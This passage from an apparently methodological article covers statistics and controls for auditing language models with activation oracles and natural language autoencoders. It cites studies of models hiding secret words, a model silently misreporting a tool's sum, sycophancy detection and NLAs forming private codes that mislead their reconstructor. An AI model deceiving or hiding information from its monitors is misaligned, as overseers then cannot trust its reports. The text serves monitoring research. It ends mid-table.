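where the sum runs over all twenty candidates v. The word with the highest confidence is the answer. Torrielli and colleagues call this forced choice.

Switching from a single free-text answer to forced choice raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B, from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B and from 43% to 55% on Gemma-3-27B. AUROC was at least 0.92 on every oracle. Among the more confident half of the answers, at least nine in ten were right.

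Most of the gain from forced choice comes from ruling out empty answers. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty words. Instead, the oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question, and on Qwen3.6-27B they sometimes wrote nothing. Such generic words take up probability that would otherwise go to the secret word.

None of the twenty free-text answers named the secret word in 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle. Forced choice still found the word in 23% to 30% of those cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. An auditor who counts zero hits in twenty answers can therefore conclude that the oracle rarely writes the word, but the activations may still contain information about it.

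Forced choice can mislead in a real audit because the confidences always add up to 100%. If the true answer is missing from the list, the method still picks one of the others, possibly with high confidence.

### Asking the oracle how sure it is

Asking an oracle for its confidence takes less compute than repeating the question, but in tests by Torrielli and colleagues the stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. After the oracle had answered, they asked it for a rating from 0 to 100. It gave 100 for both "blue" cases, the right one and the wrong one. On Gemma-2-9B it gave 100 almost every time, although 78% of its answers were wrong. AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.53 across the four oracles, and on Qwen3.6-27B the stated confidence was on average higher for wrong answers.

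The oracles' probabilities were more informative than the numbers they wrote. The researchers offered five labels from "very low" to "very high" and recorded the probability of each. "Very high" was almost always the likeliest label, but its probability tended to be greater when the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.81. The probability of the answer word itself separated right answers from wrong ones better on every oracle, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.91. That probability comes from a single answer at temperature zero, and it ranks answers about as well as agreement across twenty answers does. Agreement is still useful when the auditor can see only the tool's text, or wants a number closer to a probability and has no labelled data.

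### Consistently wrong answers

More samples give a more precise estimate of q, the probability that the tool gives a certain answer about a certain activation. The standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n) for n samples. If q is 75%, that is about 10 points with twenty samples and 4 points with a hundred. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. High agreement was a good sign in the secret-word test because the oracles' answers happened to vary more when they were wrong.

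The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested on arithmetic problems answered "10" and "12" to all of them instead of scattering in this way. It repeated these numbers whether it read the whole prompt or only the formatting tokens just before the reply. If an investigator had asked about one problem twenty times and got "12" fifteen times (invented counts), the agreement would have been 75%, the same as for the correct "blue".

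Agreement supports an answer only if the oracle gives that answer less often when it is false. If the oracle returns "12" in 75% of samples whether or not the result is 12, the answer is no evidence that the result is 12. If it returns "blue" in 75% of samples for the model that hides "blue" and in 5% for the others, each "blue" is fifteen times as likely with the first model as with any of the others.

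A constant answer can even hide a real signal. Bauer and colleagues asked one of the oracles that default to "No" whether the target model was giving in to the user's opinion. Its yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, the same as chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases where the model gave in from cases where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.83. Twenty samples at a low temperature might have produced twenty "No"s in both conditions. Jakkli and colleagues have a similar reservation about their numbers, because the true result may have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, which they did not check.

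Ordinary language models repeat errors too, and there is much more evidence about them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers by models of the GPT-4.1 family, with fifty samples per question at temperature 1. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but the correlation was weak, between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but were no more accurate.

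These models were answering questions about science and mathematics rather than activations, so the 48% does not carry over to oracles, but the mechanism does because an oracle is also a language model that tends towards certain answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes work by Tan and colleagues on errors that a model makes in every sample. Detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on these errors. This is expected because such detectors rate a repeated error as more certain than a correct answer that the model gives only some of the time.

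Asking a second model helps only if it has different biases from the first. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than their individual preferences would predict. An oracle and its target model are usually copies of the same original, so their errors may well overlap too.

### Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens

An auditor can also repeat an NLA reading at a different token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the final token's description into separate claims. It checked each claim against the text and counted how many of the earlier tokens' descriptions contained the same claim. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

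Each new token supplies a new activation, so repeating the reading across tokens can expose an error specific to one vector, which taking twenty samples from that vector cannot do. But because of clustering, ten neighbouring tokens do not provide ten independent checks. The evidence also covers only claims about the text, which a grader can look up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not show that recurring claims about the model's reasoning are more often true.

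Requiring claims to recur across tokens can also discard real information, because some of it is present at only a few tokens. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a code tool had returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception at the token with the misreported answer, but not before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They would have missed this if they had ignored claims that appeared at only one place. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions named a secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. When the model had made up a passage, however, the descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention at any token in it.

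Keeping only the claims that recur across answers works best for removing invented details. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but within a single description it called the person Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An auditor using this method would keep the theme and drop all three names.

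Lek and colleagues examined four publicly released NLAs and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. These figures overstate the number of false claims, because a correct claim about the model's own reasoning may also have no support in the text. When they trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. Both results suggest that longer training alone won't solve the problem. Changing the training objective did help. On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted with Lek and colleagues' new method, compared with 78% with the usual one.

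Some NLA errors may persist no matter how many times the query is repeated. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the NLA developed a private code: the verbalizer wrote something false, and the reconstructor used it to rebuild the activation. Training rewards such wording, so there is no reason to expect it to vary between samples. Dingeto exposed the codes by using a separately trained reconstructor. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims mattered with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered with the new one, while true claims kept their influence. It is unknown whether large NLAs develop similar codes.

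The reconstruction score cannot settle which claims are true either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time when compared with fluent versions of the same description in which one, two or four claims had been made false.

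A comparison between models gives much stronger evidence than recurrence alone. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran released NLAs on models that hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave the models identical prompts containing none of these words and read every token once, at temperature zero. The descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the prompts were identical, the other models serve as a control, and a hidden word appeared at least four times as often in descriptions of the model that hid it. Without this control, 12% would look like a failure to agree, since it is only slightly above the 10% for the wrong answer in the "blue" example.

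## An oracle with a favourite answer: the walk-or-drive experiment

Some oracles tend to give the same answer whatever the activations contain, like those that defaulted to "12" or "No". Jo measured such a preference for one of two options in an experiment small enough to check by hand. The experiment also shows how much a p-value can depend on what the investigator counts as one observation.

### The question and the responses

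The target model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but language models often recommend walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to the distance in the question. The models respond to the short distance, which is a good reason to walk, but fail to account for the errand requiring the car.

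Jo collected 210 responses from Qwen3-8B under five system-prompt conditions, with the model's extended reasoning switched on or off. Of these, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 recommended neither. The conditions came from an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Jo (2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*) found that telling Claude to work through the situation, task, action and result raised its correct answers from 0% to 85%. On Qwen3-8B, all 40 responses sampled with such instructions recommended walking, so a result from one model may not hold for another, even on the same question.

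The oracle had to predict the model's recommendation from its activations, before the recommendation appeared in the text. Jo used 16 responses that recommended walking and six that recommended driving. In each, the oracle read activations at six positions: the start of the reply, three points on the way to the recommendation, the tokens just before it, and the recommendation itself. The oracle ran at temperature zero, so all the variation in its answers comes from the responses and positions.

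Jo tested activations from the middle layer only. For responses, Jo mostly took the first ones in which a program could locate the recommendation, rather than a random sample. This rule excluded four of the ten responses that recommended driving.

### Three wordings of one question

The sixth position is the positive control. It covers eight tokens, starting at the token where the model commits to an answer, so the activations come from text that includes the answer.

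Jo first asked, "What answer is this model going to give?" The oracle identified "walk" in 2 of the 16 responses that recommended walking. Two other ways of supplying the activations each raised this to 3 of 16. In one of these, the oracle read five tokens separately, and for ten of the responses at least four of the five readings gave no answer. More readings would not have averaged out such a consistent failure. Jo then kept the activations the same and changed only the question.

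| Question to the oracle | "Walk" in the positive control | Chance of no hits in 16 more readings at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2/16 | 12% |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7/16 | 0.01% |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11/16 | Under 0.001% |

Jo had set a pass mark of about 10 in 16 before comparing the wordings, and only the last question passed. Luck is a poor explanation for the rise from 2 to 11 hits. Both questions were asked about the same 16 sets of activations, so the test should use only the responses where their results differed. In the least favourable case, the last question missed both of the first question's hits. Eleven responses would then favour the last question and two the first, which still gives a p-value of 0.011 on a one-sided sign test.

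The table's last column shows why the question's wording matters for a null result. With the first question, Jo would have had a 12% chance of finding no "walk" in 16 readings taken before the recommendation, even if the answer were as readable there as in the positive control. The true detection rate could be well below 2 in 16, since the exact 95% interval runs from 2% to 38%. At the lower end, 16 readings would usually produce no hits. With the last question, finding no "walk" in 16 readings would have been strong evidence that the answer was harder to read before the recommendation.

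Jo suspects that predicting an answer freely is too unlike the oracle's training, whereas choosing between two options is close to it. This is plausible because Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on many yes-or-no questions. But an auditor can't predict from this explanation which wording will work, so they have to run the positive control for each wording.

The positive control should also involve the same concept as the audit. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether oracles trained on activations from models hiding a secret word would become specialists in that word. They became worse at naming it instead. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on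 a model with the same word. The word could still be recovered from the internal activations of the same-word oracles, so the information had reached them but did not appear in their answers. An auditor who tested one of these oracles only on other words could have overestimated its chance of finding this one.

The question that passed Jo's control also has a weakness, because it names both options and all 16 responses in the control recommended walking. An oracle that always answered "walk" would have scored 16 out of 16.

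### What the oracle answers about unrelated text

To find out whether the oracle had such a habit, Jo asked the same question about activations from eight prompts that had nothing to do with walking or driving. They covered philosophy, arithmetic, recipes and code. Jo set aside one of the 24 readings, which mentioned both options. The answer was "drive" in 19 of the other 23 (83%) and "walk" in 4 (17%).

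Jo had decided in advance that a "walk" share between 40% and 60% on this baseline would support treating the car-wash readings as a genuine signal, and that a share of 70% or more would indicate a bias towards "walk". The actual share was 17%, outside both ranges, which indicated a bias towards "drive" instead. Jo therefore interpreted the 17% after seeing the result, but the reasoning is sound. An oracle that usually answers "drive" when it has nothing to go on is unlikely to answer "walk" without some cause, so a "walk" answer is informative.

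The oracle's answer "drive" is very weak evidence that a response recommended driving. The oracle answered "drive" for 19 of 23 texts on recipes and philosophy, so even if it had done so for all six responses that recommended driving, the one-sided p-value would be 0.37. In the positive control, where the recommendation was in the text, it answered "drive" for only three of those six, a lower rate than on recipes and philosophy, so the positive control works only for "walk".

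The 83% may reflect a preference for whichever option comes last rather than for the word "drive", since Jo's question named driving last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* controls for this by asking the question in both orders and averaging the oracle's scores. Jo reports no such check. The comparison with the baseline is valid under either explanation, as long as the preference is equally strong on car-wash prompts.

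Other tools have default answers too. The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested reported missing information in 59% of cases where the problem was complete. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe how the activations of models with a secret word differ from those of the original model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the word "book" appeared in 40% of readings of models that had a different secret word. They counted a reading as a hit if any of four samples contained the word, which raises the false-positive rate along with the hit rate. An auditor who looked only at the model whose secret word was "book" would have thought the tool worked very well.

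Further training can change a tool's default answers. Before Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained this NLA further, it mentioned "leaf" about 5% of the time for every model in their test group. Afterwards that stopped, but it mentioned "snow" up to 12.6% of the time for several models that were hiding something else. A baseline is therefore valid only for the version of the tool and the question used to measure it.

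A constant preference for one answer shifts the gap between the oracle's scores for the two options equally in every reading, so an investigator who can see the scores can still rank the readings by that gap. AUROC uses only this ranking, and Bauer and colleagues found that it also depends much less on the wording of the question than accuracy does.

### The main comparison

Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. In total, it answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 4 of 23 in the baseline. Fisher's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0007 for all 22 responses and about 0.005 for each of the two groups separately.

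The result for the six driving responses is evidence against the idea that the oracle was reading the coming recommendation, because it should then have answered "walk" less often for them than for the others. Jo suggests that the model initially leans towards walking and that long reasoning sometimes reverses this late in the response. The behaviour fits this explanation, since nine of the ten recommendations to drive came with extended reasoning switched on.

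The counts are also consistent with the oracle answering "walk" whenever the activations come from the car-wash question, whatever the model goes on to recommend. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always recommends walking, so it could have recovered the question from the activations and answered it on its own. Telling the two explanations apart requires a control that gives the oracle the text without the activations.

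The order of the readings is also inconclusive. If a commitment to walking built up during the response, "walk" should become more common from one position to the next. For the 16 walking responses, the counts of "walk" readings at the six positions were 6, 8, 9, 12, 10 and 11. Between the start of the reply and the tokens just before the recommendation, the reading changed to "walk" for seven responses and away from it for three (two-sided sign test, p = 0.34). Even the first position comes after the question, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

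Jo did find evidence against the simplest kind of text inversion, in which the oracle repeats a word from the tokens it reads. The five positions before the recommendation in each of the 22 responses gave 110 readings. The oracle answered "walk" in only 2 of the 8 readings where the tokens included "walk", compared with 64 of the 102 where they did not. The wider context had more influence. When "walk" but not "drive" appeared within 25 tokens on either side, the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of 13 readings. Jo therefore ran a further test using only the 89 readings with balanced contexts, where both words appeared within that distance.

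### Counting prompts instead of readings

The baseline's 23 readings came from eight prompts, about three from each, so they are not the independent observations that Fisher's test assumes. The readings in balanced contexts have the same problem, because each response can contribute up to five.

For the test in balanced contexts, Jo treated each response and each baseline prompt as a single observation, recording only whether most of its readings were "walk". Only one of the eight baseline prompts had a majority for "walk".

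| Observations in the test | Car-wash responses | Unrelated text | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings: one per response, just before the recommendation, against all clear baseline readings | 15/22 | 4/23 | 0.0007 |
| Majorities: one per response in balanced contexts, against one per baseline prompt | 15/22 | 1/8 | 0.010 |
| The same majorities, walking responses only | 9/16 | 1/8 | 0.051 |
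| The same majorities, driving responses only | 6/6 | 1/8 | 0.002 |

The figure 15/22 appears twice by coincidence. The first row pools single readings (10/16 and 5/6), and the second pools majorities from several positions (9/16 and 6/6). Because the two figures match, the whole change in the p-value comes from the baseline. The baseline's share of "walk" falls from 17% to 12.5%, which on its own would strengthen the result. The p-value still rises about fifteenfold, because eight observations give a much less precise estimate of the rate than 23 do.

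For the walking responses alone, the p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold, and Jo calls this result marginal. The combined result depends heavily on the six driving responses.

The 22 responses all answer the same question. They can support the claim that this oracle answers "walk" more often for the car-wash question than for unrelated text, but they count as a single observation for the broader claim that oracles can read a model's answer before the model writes it. The oracle gave a majority of "walk" answers for the car-wash question and for one of eight unrelated texts, which gives a p-value of 2/9, or 0.22. If none of the eight had produced a majority for "walk", the p-value would still be 1/9, or 0.11. Collecting a thousand more responses to the same question would not lower either figure. Supporting the broader claim would require more questions and more than one target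 model.

### The design effect

Counting each prompt once is safe, but it discards information if readings from the same prompt are only loosely related. The design effect measures how much information is left. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

Suppose an auditor takes m readings from one prompt. Each reading has variance v, and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of m variances, each equal to v, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

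(mv + m(m − 1)rv) / m² = (v/m) · (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the readings were independent, the variance would be v/m. Clustering multiplies it by the second factor, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective number of independent readings is therefore m divided by the design effect. Ten readings with a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so they carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent readings. Adding more readings can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

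The correlation r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If every prompt has the same hit rate, r is zero and each reading counts as an independent observation. If half of the prompts have a hit rate of 85% and the other half have a rate of 15%, the average rate is 50% and r is 0.35²/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.49.

When prompts have unequal numbers of readings, the average number is a reasonable substitute for m. Jo's baseline has 23 readings from 8 prompts, or about 2.9 per prompt. If r were 0.5, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 23 readings would count as about 12 independent ones. They would count as 8 if readings from the same prompt always agreed, and as 23 if they were unrelated.

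Repeated answers from language models can be strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, ten times per answer at a temperature of 0.7. On the main set of 150 answers, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. By comparison, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in cluster-randomized education studies between 0 and 0.20. The table shows how many independent readings a set of repeated readings is worth at several correlations.

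| Correlation | 3 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (upper end of the usual range in education) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 (Qwen3-1.7B as a judge) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 (Qwen3-8B as a judge) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.89 (Gemma-3-1B as a judge) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These models judged written answers, and an oracle reading activations may have a different correlation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, which reduced its 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. An auditor can estimate r for a given tool by taking several readings from each of a few dozen prompts.

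### One activation or many prompts

Whether clustering matters depends on the claim. Ten samples from one activation support a claim about that activation. To make a claim about a kind of prompt, such as requests to cheat on a test, the auditor has to use many prompts to find out how much the hit rate varies between them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation in scores on test questions, and the same formula works for readings. With n prompts and k readings of each, the variance of the average hit rate is

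(B + W/k) / n

where B is the variance of the hit rate between prompts and W is the average variance of a single reading within a prompt. Raising k reduces only the second term, while raising n reduces both. In Miller's example, rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. An auditor who can afford 100 readings then has these choices:

| Prompts | Readings per prompt | Standard error of the average hit rate |
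|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

If the auditor pooled the readings and treated them as independent, the standard error would be at most 5 points in every row, which is nearly six times too small in the first row. Miller found a similar underestimate on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

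Activations from the same response are especially easy to mistake for separate evidence because there are so many of them. To show how similar they are, Bogdan had a small reasoning model answer 50 questions and collected the activation at every token from one layer, which produced over 10,000 vectors. A simple classifier identified which of the 50 responses a vector came from more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The figure was so high that he suspected an error, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

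This similarity can make a useless detector look accurate. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier to tell from activations whether a response is deceptive, then tests it on other tokens from the same responses. The classifier can score well by matching each token to its response and that response's label, without detecting deception. Bogdan recommends keeping all tokens from a response in either the training data or the test data, or using only one token per response. Bersia and Gaintseva mention a related limitation in their own work. Their classifiers identified the secret words almost perfectly, but the training and test data both included activations from the same fine-tuned models, so the classifiers may have learned to identify the models rather than the words.

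Rewording a prompt doesn't create a new observation either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one cluster. In one measurement, this reduced 195 prompt labels to 75 independent units.

The numerator and denominator of a hit rate also have to use the same unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful output for four prompts. The rate per prompt is 4/328, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. Users see individual responses, but we can't calculate the rate per response from these figures because we don't know how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

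The design effect doesn't apply in this form when the same prompts appear in both conditions. *Who Gets Named* gave several language models identical prompts and compared their answers within each prompt. Anything unusual about a prompt then affects both sides and largely cancels out, so widening the error bars for clustering would adjust them in the wrong direction. An auditor can use this design by giving the same fifty prompts to a suspect model and the model it was fine-tuned from, then comparing the two readings for each prompt.

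## Controls that supply the text without the activation

A comparison with enough independent prompts can still mislead, because a difference in hit rates rules out only explanations that predict the same rate in both conditions. For example, a control text on another subject changes both the activation and the words it came from, so either could account for the hits. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the words the same and remove or change the activation.

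### A reading that seemed to explain a wrong answer

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLAs can show how a model solves a mathematics problem without writing out any steps. They gave three open models about 900 competition problems for school students and asked for an immediate answer. An NLA then described the activation at the last token before the answer.

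One problem was to find the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma-3-27B answered 561. The NLA reading described a search for the smallest composite "pseudoprime" and mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that behave like primes in a common test. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, so the reading appeared to show that the model had mistaken the problem for another.

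Hu and Greenblatt rewrote the reading so that it described a power of two with composite neighbours. They used the NLA's reconstructor to turn the original and rewritten texts into vectors, then steered Gemma by adding the difference between the vectors to its activation. Gemma's answer changed from 561 to 6.

A follow-up control tested whether the same evidence would appear without the activation. Gemma saw some example readings and invented new ones from the problem and its answer. Three of the ten invented readings mentioned Carmichael numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the mistake easily without seeing the reading.

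This makes the reading much weaker evidence. Even if an NLA always mentioned Carmichael numbers when a model had made this mistake, a mention would be only about three times as likely with the mistake as with an invention (1/0.3). Three hits in ten are compatible with rates from 7% to 65%, so the true ratio could be from 1.5 to 15.

The steering result was also less specific than it looked. Hu and Greenblatt repeated the procedure on 65 problems whose readings contained a possible mistake or an irrelevant idea that they could edit out. The vector made for a problem corrected its answer in 11 of the 65, and a vector made for a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10. On the 561 problem, vectors from other problems worked about 17% of the time. Disturbing the activation often seems to be enough to move the model off a wrong answer, regardless of the edited text's content. But the sample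 is too small to exclude a modest effect of the content. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points in favour of the other problems' vectors to 14 in favour of the problem's own.

In a broader check, Opus 4.7 guessed the causes of Gemma's errors with and without the readings. In 61% of cases, three graders all rated the two guesses as definitely the same. So for most errors, either the cause was obvious from the problem and the answer, or the reading did not reveal it.

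Some readings are harder to explain as inventions. When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the reading contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. The NLA is less likely to have calculated such values itself, because its readings usually lost the exact numbers in a problem. But it may have recovered more of the problem than it wrote down. Once an activation oracle in the same study could read the activations of a problem's text, it wrote out solutions to problems that the target model had got completely wrong, apparently by recovering the problems and solving them itself.

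### Identical tokens, different internal states

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which recovering the tokens at the reading position would not help. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version missing a key fact. For example, the complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gave only its floor area. From Qwen3-32B's responses they took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in a response to either version. In a third condition, the model worked on the incomplete problem until the researchers inserted the exact phrase from its response to the complete one.

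| Problem | Phrase that the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the response to the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the response to the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the response to the complete problem | 57% |

These percentages correspond to 32, 42 and 31 of 54 phrases. An auditor with only the first two rows would have found a one-sided p-value of 0.03 and might have concluded that the oracle could detect the model's confusion. The third row shows that the excess came from the words in the phrases. When the model worked on a different problem but the words were the same, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle never correctly named the missing fact.

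Even if the oracle had passed this test, the result would have been ambiguous, because the text before the phrase differed and the oracle might have recovered that text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their secret-word experiment by giving identical prompts to models that differed only in their training.

A simple classifier trained on the same activations can serve as a positive control for a failed test like this one. Jakkli and colleagues trained one for another task, in which the oracle had to detect whether the target model had changed its answer to please the user. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.77 on its training data, so its score on new data would probably be lower. The oracle scored 0.60 when it read the whole response.

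Bauer and colleagues attribute the oracle's poor result on this task mainly to its tendency to answer "No". A constant tendency would not lower an AUROC calculated from the oracle's scores, so this explanation works only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated theirs from the yes-or-no answers. The sample size may matter more. Jakkli and colleagues used ten prompts of each kind, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 a standard error of about 0.13. The 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues measured on a similar task therefore lies within the 95% interval.

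### How much text to supply, and to which reader

A text-only control gives a language model the words and the question but no activations. The result depends on how much of the text the model gets. Jakkli and colleagues took 2,300 points where a reasoning model was about to revise its work and asked the oracle why. About 230 of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, but a language model given only the preceding text could answer more than half of those cases, leaving about 100 that it could not.

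In another comparison, a language model that saw only the tokens whose activations the oracle had read was right in none of 181 cases. When it also saw the user's prompt, it was right in 51. The first control is too weak and exaggerates the oracle's advantage, because the oracle can also recover earlier text. When the task was to name the previous token in the target model's reasoning, the oracle scored 45%, and a language model that saw the same tokens as the oracle scored 20%. A fair text-only control therefore has to include everything the target model had read up to that point.

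Jakkli and colleagues then changed the earlier reasoning while keeping the tokens at the reading position the same. In one response, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed correctly, from algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit", but the new text had mentioned the units digit just before the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 such edits, and in all 8 it repeated a word from just before the reading position. None of the 15 edits showed it reading anything deeper, but with so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

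The comparison also depends on which model reads the text. Bauer and colleagues found that on a similar task the original oracle, released by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, beat Qwen3-8B given the full text when the oracle could read the last fifty activations. A stronger model than Qwen3-8B might have found the answer in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing show that readers can differ greatly in what they infer from the same text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of blog authors, the period in which books were written and the native language of people writing in English. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, the model was more accurate when given NLA readings of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The NLA revealed knowledge that Qwen3-8B could not report when asked, but an auditor with access to Opus 4.8 would not have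 needed the NLA to answer the question.

The oracle does pass a text-only test when researchers add something to the activations that is not in the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak vector for the concept of pirates to the target model's activations. The model's reply barely changed, and a language model given that reply detected nothing, but the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea".

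### An oracle with nothing to read

An oracle is a capable language model with its own knowledge, even when it receives no activations. Jakkli and colleagues tested this on topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They asked the oracle, with and without the target model's activations, whether the target was hiding information.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the text |
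|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tiananmen | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Uyghurs | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 5/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 |

The oracle appeared to detect censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and 7 of 9 without them. An auditor who saw only the first column could have reported the 5 of 9 as successful detection. The difference is well within chance (two-sided p = 0.62), so the activations did not necessarily make the oracle worse, but these results don't show that they helped. The oracle comes from the same original model as its target and knows the same censored facts. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training it to answer questions about hidden information also weakened its own censorship. The workshop version of their study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends including a run without activations in every evaluation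 of an oracle.

### Ten right answers against seven

Jakkli and colleagues got a more encouraging result when the oracle chose from four possible reasons for a change in the model's reasoning. The oracle answered 10 of 15 questions correctly (66%), while a language model that saw only the tokens at the reading position answered 7 correctly (47%).

The oracle did much better than random guessing, which would get ten or more of the 15 questions right about once in 1,250 attempts. But it beat the text-only model by only three questions, and Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.46. With a separate set of questions for each, the researchers would have needed about 100 questions per set to detect a true difference between 67% and 47% four times out of five.

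Fisher's test also ignores that both answered the same 15 questions. As in Jo's comparison of wordings, only the questions on which their results differed should count. McNemar's test, designed for paired data, treats each of these as a coin toss.

The published totals don't show how many questions only the oracle or only the text-only model got right, but they limit the possibilities. At one extreme, the oracle also got right all seven questions that the text-only model did. The oracle alone was then right on three questions, and the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. At the other extreme, the oracle alone was right on eight questions and the text-only model alone on five, which gives 0.58. No possible split comes close to 0.05. To get below that with so few questions, the oracle alone would have had to be right on at least six and the text-only model alone on none.

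The result is therefore only weak evidence that oracles do better with fixed options, but Torrielli and colleagues confirmed this advantage in their larger secret-word test.

### What each control rules out

The table lists the controls and the explanation that each excludes if the hit rate is clearly higher with the real activation.

| Control | What the investigator does | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
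|---|---|---|---|
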